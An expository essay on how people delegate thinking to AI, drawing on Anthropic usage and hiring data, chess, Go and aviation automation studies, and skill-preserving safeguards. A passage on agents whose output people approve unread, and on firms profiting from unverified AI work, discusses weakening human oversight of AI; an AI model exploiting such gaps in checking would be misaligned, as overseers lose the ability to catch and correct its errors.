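The Anthropic Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), one of the most detailed series, tracks how people use Claude, the company's AI system. For each edition, Anthropic samples conversations, uses an automated classifier to sort them into five types, and combines the types into two groups.

| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Gives Claude a task and takes the result with little back-and-forth | Automation |
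| Feedback loop | Gives Claude a task, then asks for changes, such as a more casual tone | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through the task with Claude over several rounds | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks Claude to explain something | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

"Augmentation" here describes only how people use AI, and the classifier can't measure whether they did better with Claude than they would have alone.

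Task iteration comes closest to coupled modelling, but the classification is based only on what people type. An analyst who asks for a forecast in one message and then spends an hour checking it against her own understanding of the market is classified as directive. A colleague who goes through ten rounds with Claude and accepts its reasoning every time is classified as augmented.

The Index also differs from the delegation share because its percentages are of conversations, while the delegation share is a percentage of all of a person's thinking tasks. If the analyst goes from two conversations a day to twenty with the same mix of types, she has handed over much more of her work, but the Index's percentages don't change.

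### A rise and a reversal

The table shows the results for Claude.ai, the chat service. The first two figures for August are derived from the changes Anthropic reported three months later. A few percent of conversations belong to neither group.

| Month | Augmentation | Automation | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

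Between January and August 2025, people seemed to be moving quickly toward "directive" conversations, in which they hand over whole tasks. At that pace, these would have made up more than half of all conversations by about March 2026. Instead, their share fell, and by February 2026 augmentation had risen slightly to 53%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

Anthropic still believes that the underlying trend is toward automation and that the August figure exaggerated it, because the automated share was higher in November than in January. This is weak evidence for a trend, since the difference is four percentage points and the share had just moved by that much in three months.

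Anthropic suggests that new features, such as a memory that carries over between conversations, drew people back into working with Claude step by step. The kind of work in the sample also changed. Anthropic (2026) reports that by February programming was moving out of the chat service, coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations, and personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. Changes like these can shift the percentages even if nobody works differently. By another of Anthropic's measures, users gave Claude slightly more freedom to make decisions in February than in November, even though augmentation had risen.

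Companies can also connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface (API), so that nobody has to type anything. In its September 2025 edition, Anthropic classified 77% of this business use as automation. By February 2026 that share had dropped sharply, but much of the new traffic came from Claude Code, a programming agent that splits one job into many small requests, each of which the classifier labels separately. The drop therefore doesn't show that firms had brought people back into these processes. Two plainly automated uses, sales outreach and market trading, had at least doubled their share of the traffic.

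### From chats to agents

The chat series also covers a shrinking part of what people do with Claude. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) notes that most people used Claude by chatting a year earlier, but sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that an agent carries out by itself. The company therefore had a classifier rate how much Claude decided on its own, from 1 (nothing) to 5 (nearly everything). Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chats and sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

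About a third of the difference arose because people used Claude Code for different things, and the rest because they delegated more of the same kind of work. Half of the chat and Cowork conversations that produced a blog post took 13 or more exchanges, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human message.

The gap remained, at 0.26 points, when Anthropic compared only sessions that ran on Sonnet, one of its mid-range models, so a more capable AI can't be the whole explanation. Convenience seems more likely, since it is easy to let an agent finish the job when it can do so without asking further questions. But people who open a programming agent to write a blog post may have meant to delegate the whole post anyway.

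The same edition is more encouraging about well-paid work. In conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote about a third more per turn than for tasks from the worst-paid third, and users took about one and a half times as many turns. So people stayed involved where Claude did the most, though the tasks may also just have been longer. The number of turns also doesn't measure whether users' remarks improved anything.

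### What people do as they gain experience

In chat, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to hand over a task outright, and more likely to work through it in several rounds. This is the opposite of what we would expect if practice with AI led people steadily toward full outsourcing. Claude also judged the longer-standing users' conversations successful about five percentage points more often, or about three when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task.

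This comparison is between different people, so it doesn't show that anyone changed. Early users were often programmers with demanding work, and the disappointed ones had already left. Following the same accounts from their first week would show whether people changed, and Anthropic presumably has the data to do it.

Experienced users of agents give them more freedom. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They have stopped approving every step and instead watch for trouble. Their delegation share rises, but they may still contribute as much as before if they can recognise trouble. Bainbridge's operators, who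 were in the same position, had learned to recognise it by doing the work themselves.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their conversations. Of these users, 68% said they learned more with AI, and heavy delegators said so about as often as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that these are self-assessments and don't rule out a loss of skill. But when it surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, some worried about losing deeper technical competence or the ability to supervise the AI.

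### Software, the most advanced case

Programmers have handed over more of their work than almost anyone. At Google, AI wrote about a quarter of new code in late 2024 and about half in late 2025. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites a statement by chief executive Sundar Pichai that the share had reached about three quarters by 2026. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude's share of the code its engineers add to the company's software rose from low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Both companies measured these shares themselves and sell AI for programming.

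Writing code is only part of a programmer's thinking. Someone must also decide what the software should do, how its parts should fit together and whether the result is right. An engineer who makes these decisions and has AI write the code has still done much of the thinking. At Google, engineers still approve the code that AI writes. Approval can mean an hour of careful reading or a click, and the percentage of code written by AI is the same either way.

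AI can also write a high share of the code without replacing any human work. If an engineer still writes her usual 100 lines a week and AI adds 400, AI's share is 80%. This may explain part of the rise at Anthropic. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the number of commits (saved changes to code) per engineer there grew about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026. Employees outside the technical departments went from two sessions a month with programming agents to 90. One sales representative built a dashboard in a few hours. The representative would probably never have programmed it by hand, so no programming skill was lost.

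Anthropic has also tried to measure its research work as a whole, using a scale of automation levels from the research institute Epoch AI, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. At one level, people and AI collaborate on a task. At the next, AI "leads", meaning it does the whole task under human supervision. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work in August was at one of these two levels, so collaboration still accounted for at least 64%.

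This figure comes closest to showing collaboration turn into handover, and the change took only six months. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a person still supervised all of it. Anthropic also released more capable models during those months, so the AI's improvement is a more obvious explanation than convenience or competition.

Help Net Security (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. If the agents would have failed without that help, people were contributing a great deal in few words. But the figure doesn't distinguish between correcting a wrong assumption and only granting access to a file.

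### Where the work waits for people

If people still do an essential part of the work, output should grow more slowly than the part that AI does. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* If both figures applied to the same projects, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

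The work people still do is a plausible reason. A team can write code faster than it can test the product, agree on a design or persuade customers to install it. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, these slower tasks would be weak links. But much of the additional code may be worth little, in which case removing people from those tasks would not speed anything up.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe a similar bottleneck inside one company. By August 2026, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The share of sessions that people spent setting up,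 directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring.

In his commentary *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, software engineer Hochstein (2026) connects this to an old idea in safety research, that automation leaves people with different work rather than less work. He also notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An agent left idle overnight because its user has gone home costs almost nothing.

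A person can be the bottleneck without improving the result, since someone who approves everything unread also keeps the agents waiting. The longer the agents wait, the more a firm gains by dropping the approval. If waiting really takes up 80% of the time, a rival whose agents never stopped to ask could finish the same job in a fifth of the time.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this temptation in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling, while checking the result is limited by human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and firms find it profitable to use unverified work. The firm keeps the gain, while others bear part of the risk. The theory fits what happened at Anthropic, where employees can't read everything their agents produce. If the theory is right, the unread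 part will grow. A company could test this by logging how much of its agents' output anybody opens.

### Pressure from employers

Some employers now demand that people use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that AI use would count in performance reviews and that teams asking for more people would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. He and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers who were under a mandate to double their output. At Anthropic, hiring managers commented on candidates' experience with AI tools in about 5% of assessments for technical jobs in 2024 and about three times as often by 2026, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

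People can lose their jobs for refusing to use AI. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 American firms that use Claude. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that five of the firms had pushed out employees who would not use AI, while only two had eliminated a role because AI could do all of it. The firms were all Anthropic customers and were not chosen at random, so the share of all employers that have pushed out such employees is probably lower.

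Some of the firms also monitor their staff closely. *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (Qubit, 2026), a Hungarian account of the same interviews, describes a department head who checks every morning how much each person got done per hour. Elsewhere the pressure was too weak to make people spend the time they saved on more work. One manager complained that employees, who had delegated plenty of work to AI for their own convenience, kept quiet about the ten hours a week it freed up and walked their dogs.

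Experts could sometimes resist their employers. One firm tried to double the output of its expert reviewers with an automated approval process. The reviewers wouldn't cooperate, and managers considered offering them gift cards.

In a talk reported by Stackpole in *'AI gravity' is pulling you toward dependency. Here's how to push back*, Eric So, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, claims that people find it hard to hold back from using AI when they can't tell which of their peers are using it. Someone who suspects that everyone else's work is AI-assisted has to match it or look slow. This is So's observation about behaviour, and he gives no data for it.

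Developers may also be unwilling to work without AI when nobody pressures them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran the 2025 trial in which developers were slower with AI but believed they were faster. When it began a follow-up, it had trouble recruiting people who would let some of their tasks be randomly assigned to be done without AI. In February 2026, METR reported that 30% to 50% of participants had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The follow-up therefore probably left out the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR considered its new speed estimates unreliable.

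METR paid these developers by the hour, so they wouldn't lose pay by working slowly. Their reluctance to work without AI suggests that they found it convenient or believed it had become better at those tasks. It doesn't show that they had lost the ability to do the tasks themselves, since people who dislike washing clothes by hand can still know how to do it.

Managers may order staff to use AI because a rival has done so, because investors expect it, or because they think it works, so such an order is also not by itself evidence of competition between firms. The selection argument also requires that firms that delegate more grow faster because of it. Financial Express reports a comparison of 192 Anthropic engineers who adopted programming agents with 74 who didn't. The adopters' code output rose sharply, but the comparison covers only one firm and doesn't measure profit. To isolate the effect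 of competition, researchers would have to compare similar firms with many and with few rivals, before and after a capable AI became available.

### Fewer beginners

Firms can hand over thinking to AI by not hiring people to do it, even if their current employees work as before. About two thirds of the 58 firms in Anthropic's interviews said they hired fewer people than they would have without AI. Six of them, all start-ups built around AI, estimated that they would otherwise need four times as many employees. Ten firms had hired additional people because of AI, mostly to introduce and support it.

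Beginners seem to be the most affected. *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, cites the "Canaries" study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. The study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 16% relative to others, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 19%. Brookings also cites Hosseini and Lichtinger, who analysed 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. They found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior hiring sharply compared with firms that didn't, but made few layoffs, and their senior employment barely changed.

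Anthropic's own hiring follows the same pattern. Juniors made up 27% of its new technical staff in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. In an April survey, about a third of managers in machine learning said they were hiring less because of AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said in an interview reported by The Decoder that the company now hires more people with long experience "because the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

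These percentages make the change look larger than it was. Juniors' share of all technical staff at Anthropic fell from 21% to 14%, but the company tripled in size within a year. Even allowing for slower growth in its technical departments, it probably employed over 80% more junior technical staff at the end than at the beginning. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) relays outside researchers' doubts, given to the Guardian, about the motives behind the study and its framing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and a study in which its product does the work of many people could help the sale.

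In a study of occupations exposed to AI, Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022, but some signs that employers were hiring fewer young people. According to TechInformed, the rate at which young people started jobs in those occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that is barely statistically significant. Unemployment figures can also miss the problem because they leave out people who aren't looking for work, such as a graduate who can't find a first job and goes back to university.

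AI may not be the only reason for the gap between young workers and others. Most occupations exposed to AI are desk jobs, which many people have done from home since the pandemic. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so firms with remote staff had a reason to prefer experienced people before AI could do much. Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison between firms that adopted AI and other firms only partly rules out this explanation, because early adopters may also have the most remote work. The remote-work explanation would gain support if young workers had fared just as badly in remote jobs that AI can't do.

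Whatever the cause, people who are never hired don't get the practice that would make them experts. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Expertise builds up through routine work, so automating that work reduces the number of people who will later be able to check the AI. Catrinescu's model also predicts a shortage of juniors first and of seniors years later. So far the hiring records show only the shortage of juniors. Brookings treats the shortage of seniors as nearly certain and calls it a coordination failure, because each firm saves money by not training beginners and counts on recruiting experts whom nobody else is training either. But Brookings has only a few years of hiring evidence for a twenty-year forecast. If experts become scarce, their pay will rise, and firms may then start training people again.

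Those who do get hired may also learn less, depending on which tasks AI leaves them. Anthropic estimated what would remain of various jobs without the tasks people already bring to Claude. Property managers would lose the bookkeeping but keep the negotiations, so their jobs would require more skill. Travel agents would lose the planning of complicated trips and keep ticket sales, so their jobs would require less skill, which is deskilling in the older sense. A trainee travel agent who only sells tickets has no opportunity to learn planning. According to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, a Japanese account of Anthropic's interviews, junior lawyers at one interviewed firm learned less from drafting once AI wrote the first drafts of some documents, so the firm had them edit the AI's drafts together with senior colleagues.

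## Earlier cases with a long record: chess, Go and flying

Usage and hiring records for current AI go back only a few years, too short for a shortage of experts to appear or a skill to die out. Airline pilots and chess players have worked with capable machines for decades, and Go players for about ten years. Chess is especially useful because one version of the game bars machines and another allows them.

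### Human-computer teams in chess

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. In June 1998 he and Veselin Topalov played the first match of *advanced chess*, in León, Spain, and tied 3–3. In advanced chess, each player may consult a chess engine (a program that searches for good moves and evaluates them) but makes the final choice.

*Freestyle chess* went further and let teams use any people, programs and databases. Eight online tournaments between 2005 and 2008 paid out 132,000 euros in prizes. Grandmasters took part, but two amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first tournament. According to *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, Kasparov concluded that a weak player who worked well with a machine could beat a strong player who worked less well with one.

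One tournament is weak evidence for such a general rule, but later research also supports it. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in conventional, human-computer and engine tournaments, and found that engines made the players' traditional chess abilities obsolete. If so, people in freestyle teams could make a real contribution for some years without being especially good at chess.

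It is less clear how much better the teams were than the engines of their day. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, used a later and stronger engine to judge 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often they matched the later engine's first-choice move, but did slightly worse than the engines when he ranked them by average error size. Both results are possible if the teams found the best move more often but made larger errors when they missed it. Many of the engines also had more time, with two hours for the first 40 moves, while the teams had 60 to 90 minutes for a game plus 15 to 30 seconds a move.

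Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a blog post linked to Tyler Cowen's book *Average Is Over*, lists four things a person could add:

- steering the engine's search toward promising lines of play
- noticing where several engines disagree and having them look more closely there
- deciding when to spend time on a move and when to play at once
- preparing a trap in an opening that the opponent's program is known to play

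Better engines made most of these harder. Engines still disagreed sometimes, but a person had to search longer to find a serious disagreement, and then had less idea which engine to trust.

People also needed time to improve on an engine's play. By 2013, they had long been unable to do so in games lasting a minute or less. In 90-minute games, the best human-engine teams had been stronger than engines alone around 2008, but by 2013 some players doubted that people still helped. People did still help in games played at a day per move. The human contribution seems to have disappeared from fast games first. A firm that competes on speed might likewise stop benefiting from human help years before one that competes on quality, even if both use the same AI.

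### Whether people now add nothing

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero program taught itself chess within a day and beat a champion engine. Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) concluded that a person now added "absolutely nothing" to a human-computer team. avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* quotes the writer Gwern as saying that the era of such teams in chess "lasted barely a decade". Kasparov disagreed in 2017, saying he was confident that a team with the right operator could still beat the best machines.

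In a 2017 freestyle chess tournament, an engine came first and the best human-computer team came third. This is better evidence about such teams than AlphaZero's victory, in which none took part. But it was a single event, and we can infer little from it about slower games, in which people have more time to help.

In correspondence chess, players send each other moves over months, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, the final of the 32nd world championship ran from June 2020 to October 2022, and players had 50 days for every ten moves. Of its 136 games, 119 were draws. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Without his games, 116 of 120 were draws, or about 97%.

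Jon Edwards of the United States won that final on a tie-break, with 2 wins and 14 draws. He writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) that one win came from his opponent's clerical error. Before players had useful engines, Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses.

One of Edwards's games also shows what a person could once add to an engine's analysis. Engines of the time favoured a line that kept him a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame was a draw because his opponent could block every way forward, but the engines could not search far enough ahead to detect this. He chose a different rook move and eventually won.

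In the world final, he tried an even longer plan. He spent dozens of moves shifting his pieces behind a fixed line of pawns to make his opponent advance one particular pawn. Finishing the plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which chess rules treat as a draw, so he changed plans, but the game was still drawn. He thinks long manoeuvres like this may be the main hope left for people.

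Since then, winning has become even harder. Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) puts the draw rate at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), one contributor expected that the only win might come from somebody copying an engine's move incorrectly.

These draws are strong evidence that no player adds enough to beat another, but they don't show that people add nothing. Every team has both a person and an engine, so if each person prevented one mistake per game, the games would still end in draws. Draws also become more common as play improves, even without machines. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. Once both sides play nearly perfectly,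 a stronger player has no mistakes left to exploit.

Engines are still the most likely cause of the recent rise in draws. Contributors to a forum discussion, *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* (2021), reported a draw rate above 95% among top correspondence players but no upward trend among the lowest-rated, who may use engines less.

By the budget test, chess is in its AI period if every dollar does more good when spent on hardware than on a person. A correspondence player may spend hundreds of hours on a tournament, and an ordinary wage for those hours would buy a lot of computing. But the test has no clear answer if neither the player's hours nor the extra hardware would win more games, which may be the case when opponents already play almost perfectly.

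To settle the question, organisers could enter an engine by itself, with the same hardware and thinking time as the teams, and a second engine with extra hardware worth as much as a player's time. They would also need a finer scoring system. Venceslav Rutar's system gives three points to the player with more material at the end of a drawn game and one point to the opponent. A tournament with 13 strong players began testing it in November 2025. Other organisers have tried set openings, according to *ICCF tries to value draws*, a thread started by Uski. Until somebody compares the teams with engines alone, the best-supported conclusion is that people now contribute too little in top correspondence chess to win games.

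### Why people still learn to play chess

Ordinary tournament chess developed differently because organisers bar players from using engines during a game. A player who let an engine do all her thinking at home would play badly at the board. Competition therefore rewards unaided skill, as it does in programming contests that ban AI.

The ban on engines is worth enforcing because people want to watch other people play. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess* claims that nobody watches engines play each other. That is one blogger's impression, but the ban would make little sense if spectators and sponsors cared only about the quality of the moves.

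Engines have also helped people practise. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied how the first home chess computers affected about 20,000 tournament players between 1970 and 2000. Shops in Western Europe started selling these machines in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union could hardly get one before 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka found that Western players pulled ahead after 1977 and that Soviet players caught up after 1989.

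Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points. That increases a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. The effect is small, but the study measured only whether the computers were on sale in a player's region, so the average includes players who never used one.

The two regions differed in many other ways, especially after 1989, but some details suggest that the computers helped players improve. Early models made better opponents when the person played white, and players improved more with white than with black. Only players weaker than the available machines benefited. Players with few tournaments nearby gained the most, presumably because they had few people to practise with.

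People sometimes blunder because they are tired or distracted, but computers don't. Players who had access to chess computers for training also became less successful at exploiting such blunders in games against people.

These machines were opponents, so their owners had to find every move themselves. In Poulidis's recent chess experiment, players who could ask an AI for solutions improved less than those who couldn't. A strong chess program can therefore help or hinder learning, depending on whether it makes the player think.

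### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, machines overtook the best players much more suddenly. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and by 2017 other programs were also stronger than any person. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined what happened to professional play, using 5.8 million moves taken from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021.

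The researchers judged each professional's move with KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any person. KataGo chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. The professional's move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points. For example, if KataGo's move gave a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gave 49%, the professional's move scored 97.

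To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their records. The earlier this move came, the more novel the game.

The quality of professional moves had barely changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo. Players also left known sequences earlier. The regression results show how the two changes fit together:

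| Type of move | Gain in quality after AI | Gap to familiar moves before AI | Gap after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.6 points | – | – |
| New | 1.1 points | 0.6 points worse | 0.1 points worse |

New moves were a noticeable risk before AlphaGo, but almost as good as familiar ones afterward. A gain of 0.6 percentage points in the chance of winning is small for one move, but a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. Against an opponent who had not improved, the gains would add up to very roughly 18 percentage points.

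Memorising the machine's moves can't explain all of the improvement in professionals' play, so they seem to have learned something more general about which moves are good. When Shin and colleagues excluded the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the others still showed a similar improvement. Players also improved between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before, and they chose better replies when an opponent had just departed from the machine's preferred line.

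The study can't prove that AI caused the improvement, because every professional got access to it at about the same time, which left no comparison group. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether novelty caused the better play or only accompanied it. Still, no comparable jump occurred in the previous 66 years.

These results measure unaided skill, since professionals play their games without AI. Huang and Vishnoi's model predicts full outsourcing once a machine is better than any person, but it assumes people can delegate freely. Go competition rules forbid players from delegating any of their moves.

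### Which flying skills fade

An airline pilot can hand over most of a flight to automated systems. The autopilot moves the controls, a flight management computer follows the route the pilots entered, and another system warns the crew when an instrument fails. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator to test what happens without these aids.

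The pilots' skill with the controls was mostly intact. Only 2 of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off, yet the group made few serious errors when following the route by hand. Their main difficulty was holding the right speed after breaking off a landing, when a lot happens at once.

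The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that hand-flying requires. When they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer, many lost track of where they were or what came next.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a serious error |
|---|---|
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
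| Stay above the minimum altitude on the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

The pilots could still operate the old equipment. Their more serious errors happened when they didn't check the chart and work out the next step.

Casner and colleagues also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong, but many did not find the cause in time. When an altimeter gave late readings, 12 of the 16 pilots strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 set off the stall warning, and half set it off four times or more.

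Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and took longer to deal with the airspeed failure. Budzyń and colleagues suspected a similar lapse of attention in the Polish endoscopists. But with only 16 pilots, the study can't show whether mind-wandering weakened their skills or something else caused both.

The study also does not measure how much skill the pilots had lost, because it did not test them before they flew automated aircraft and had no comparison group that still navigated the old way. The conditions were harder than usual, since the pilots flew to an unfamiliar airport and the copilot had instructions not to point out problems. But Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and others that did test people before and after four months without flying. Their hand skills had lasted well, while their memory for procedures and other mental skills had declined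 significantly.

Bainbridge worried about both manual and mental skills. The flying evidence suggests that mental skills need more practice than manual ones, which matters for language models because they take over mental work. The evidence also casts doubt on mathematical models that treat a person's skill as one number with one rate of forgetting.

### Rules on hand-flying practice

Aviation regulators already limit how long a pilot may go without practice. When Casner and colleagues wrote, US pilots could go almost two years without flying before flying alone in good visibility, but only six months before flying on instruments. These limits are based on the time since a pilot last flew. The 747 pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, yet none practised navigating by beacon alone. A busy pilot can therefore satisfy such a rule while some skills go unused for years.

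In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage hand-flying in suitable conditions. From 2019 it required airline pilots to practise flying by hand through several situations in a simulator. One was the loss of reliable airspeed readings, which had brought nearly all of Casner's pilots close to a stall.

When a regulator only advises airlines to keep their pilots in practice, an airline that follows the advice pays for practice that its rivals can skip. A requirement makes every airline under that regulator pay, so none can save money by letting its pilots' skills fade.

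Casner and colleagues recommended more practice in navigation and fault-finding, and suggested that pilots could follow the computer's work more actively. Like Bainbridge, they doubted that people can keep their minds on a system that seldom fails. Practice alone may not be enough either. Pilots who said their airline's training covered puzzling instrument readings handled the faults no better than the others, perhaps because the training repeated a few familiar failures.

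### Four features that may protect skill

| | Tournament chess | Professional Go | Correspondence chess | Airline flying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone test unaided performance? | Yes, in every game | Yes, in every game | No | Partly, in simulators |
| Does someone pay for it? | Yes, sponsors and audiences | Yes, sponsors and audiences | Hardly anyone | Yes, airlines |
| Is failure costly and visible? | Yes, a mistake can lose the game | Yes, a mistake can lose the game | Yes, but engines prevent most mistakes | Yes, but serious failures are rare |
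| May rivals use the machine without limit? | Only in training | Only in training | Yes | No, regulators require trained pilots |
| What happened to people's skill or contribution? | Skill survived | Skill improved | Contribution shrank to almost nothing | Hand skills mostly lasted, and mental skills were weak |

Tournament and correspondence chess are the most useful pair to compare because players have the same engines in both, but only correspondence players can use them during a game. A correspondence player who refused to use an engine would lose to rivals who used one. Competition and better machines pushed these players toward outsourcing. Convenience had little to do with it, since people who spend two years on 16 games are not trying to save effort.

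Flying suggests that high stakes alone don't protect every skill. Airlines pay pilots well and a crash is disastrous, but the pilots still struggled with navigation tasks they no longer practised. In Go and tournament chess, by contrast, every game tests the whole skill.

Four cases are too few to show which features matter, since the features often occur together. Correspondence chess players may also differ from tournament players. People remember these cases partly because the skills survived or attracted attention. Clerks who once did long sums by hand had no spectators, and most employers stopped paying for that skill once machines could do it.

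### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

Chess and Go are narrow tasks with clear results. A player knows within hours whether she has won, and a strong engine can show her which moves were wrong. Many tasks that people give to language models lack this kind of feedback. The drinks-company analyst waits months for the sales figures, and even then she may not know whether a forecast failed because of bad reasoning or an unusually cool summer. She therefore has less chance than Go players did to learn from the AI.

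Chess and Go also stay human because their rules ban machine help, and such a ban would defeat the purpose of most work. A chess audience pays to see a person find the moves, but a bottling plant that pays for an accurate forecast has no reason to prefer one that a person made alone. Correspondence chess may be the better guide for ordinary firms, because every player may use a machine and only the result counts. Even so, it is unusual in that nobody can contribute more once both sides play almost perfectly, whereas a forecaster can still gain from a fact that no database holds.

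Flying is closer to ordinary work than chess or Go, since passengers want to arrive safely and don't mind who flies the plane. But airlines know most of the tasks a pilot must take over in an emergency, so they can have pilots rehearse them in a simulator. The tasks people give a language model change from week to week, so an employer would find it harder to decide what staff should practise.

Language models also cover much more of a person's thinking. A chess engine proposes moves, and a flight management computer follows a route the crew has chosen. The analyst can use the same AI to choose the method, make the forecast, check it and write the email explaining it to her manager.

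## Safeguards that keep people in practice, and whether they survive competition

Employers whose staff use language models can't rehearse most emergencies as airlines do, so they need more general measures. *Managing the Human Fallback* takes a list from Keren and colleagues (2026): settings without AI, a minimum number of cases that workers handle unaided before they get access, access in stages, and a rule that workers commit to a judgement before consulting the AI. Developers can also make the AI ask questions or give hints instead of answering.

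Safeguards that keep people in practice can help them catch the AI's errors now or keep them able to work without AI later. A safeguard may do one without the other, and researchers have mostly tested whether people catch errors.

### Committing to an answer first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature, such as a checklist or a delay, that interrupts a quick decision and makes people think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such features on 199 people recruited online who received AI advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, which they could then revise, or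 wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

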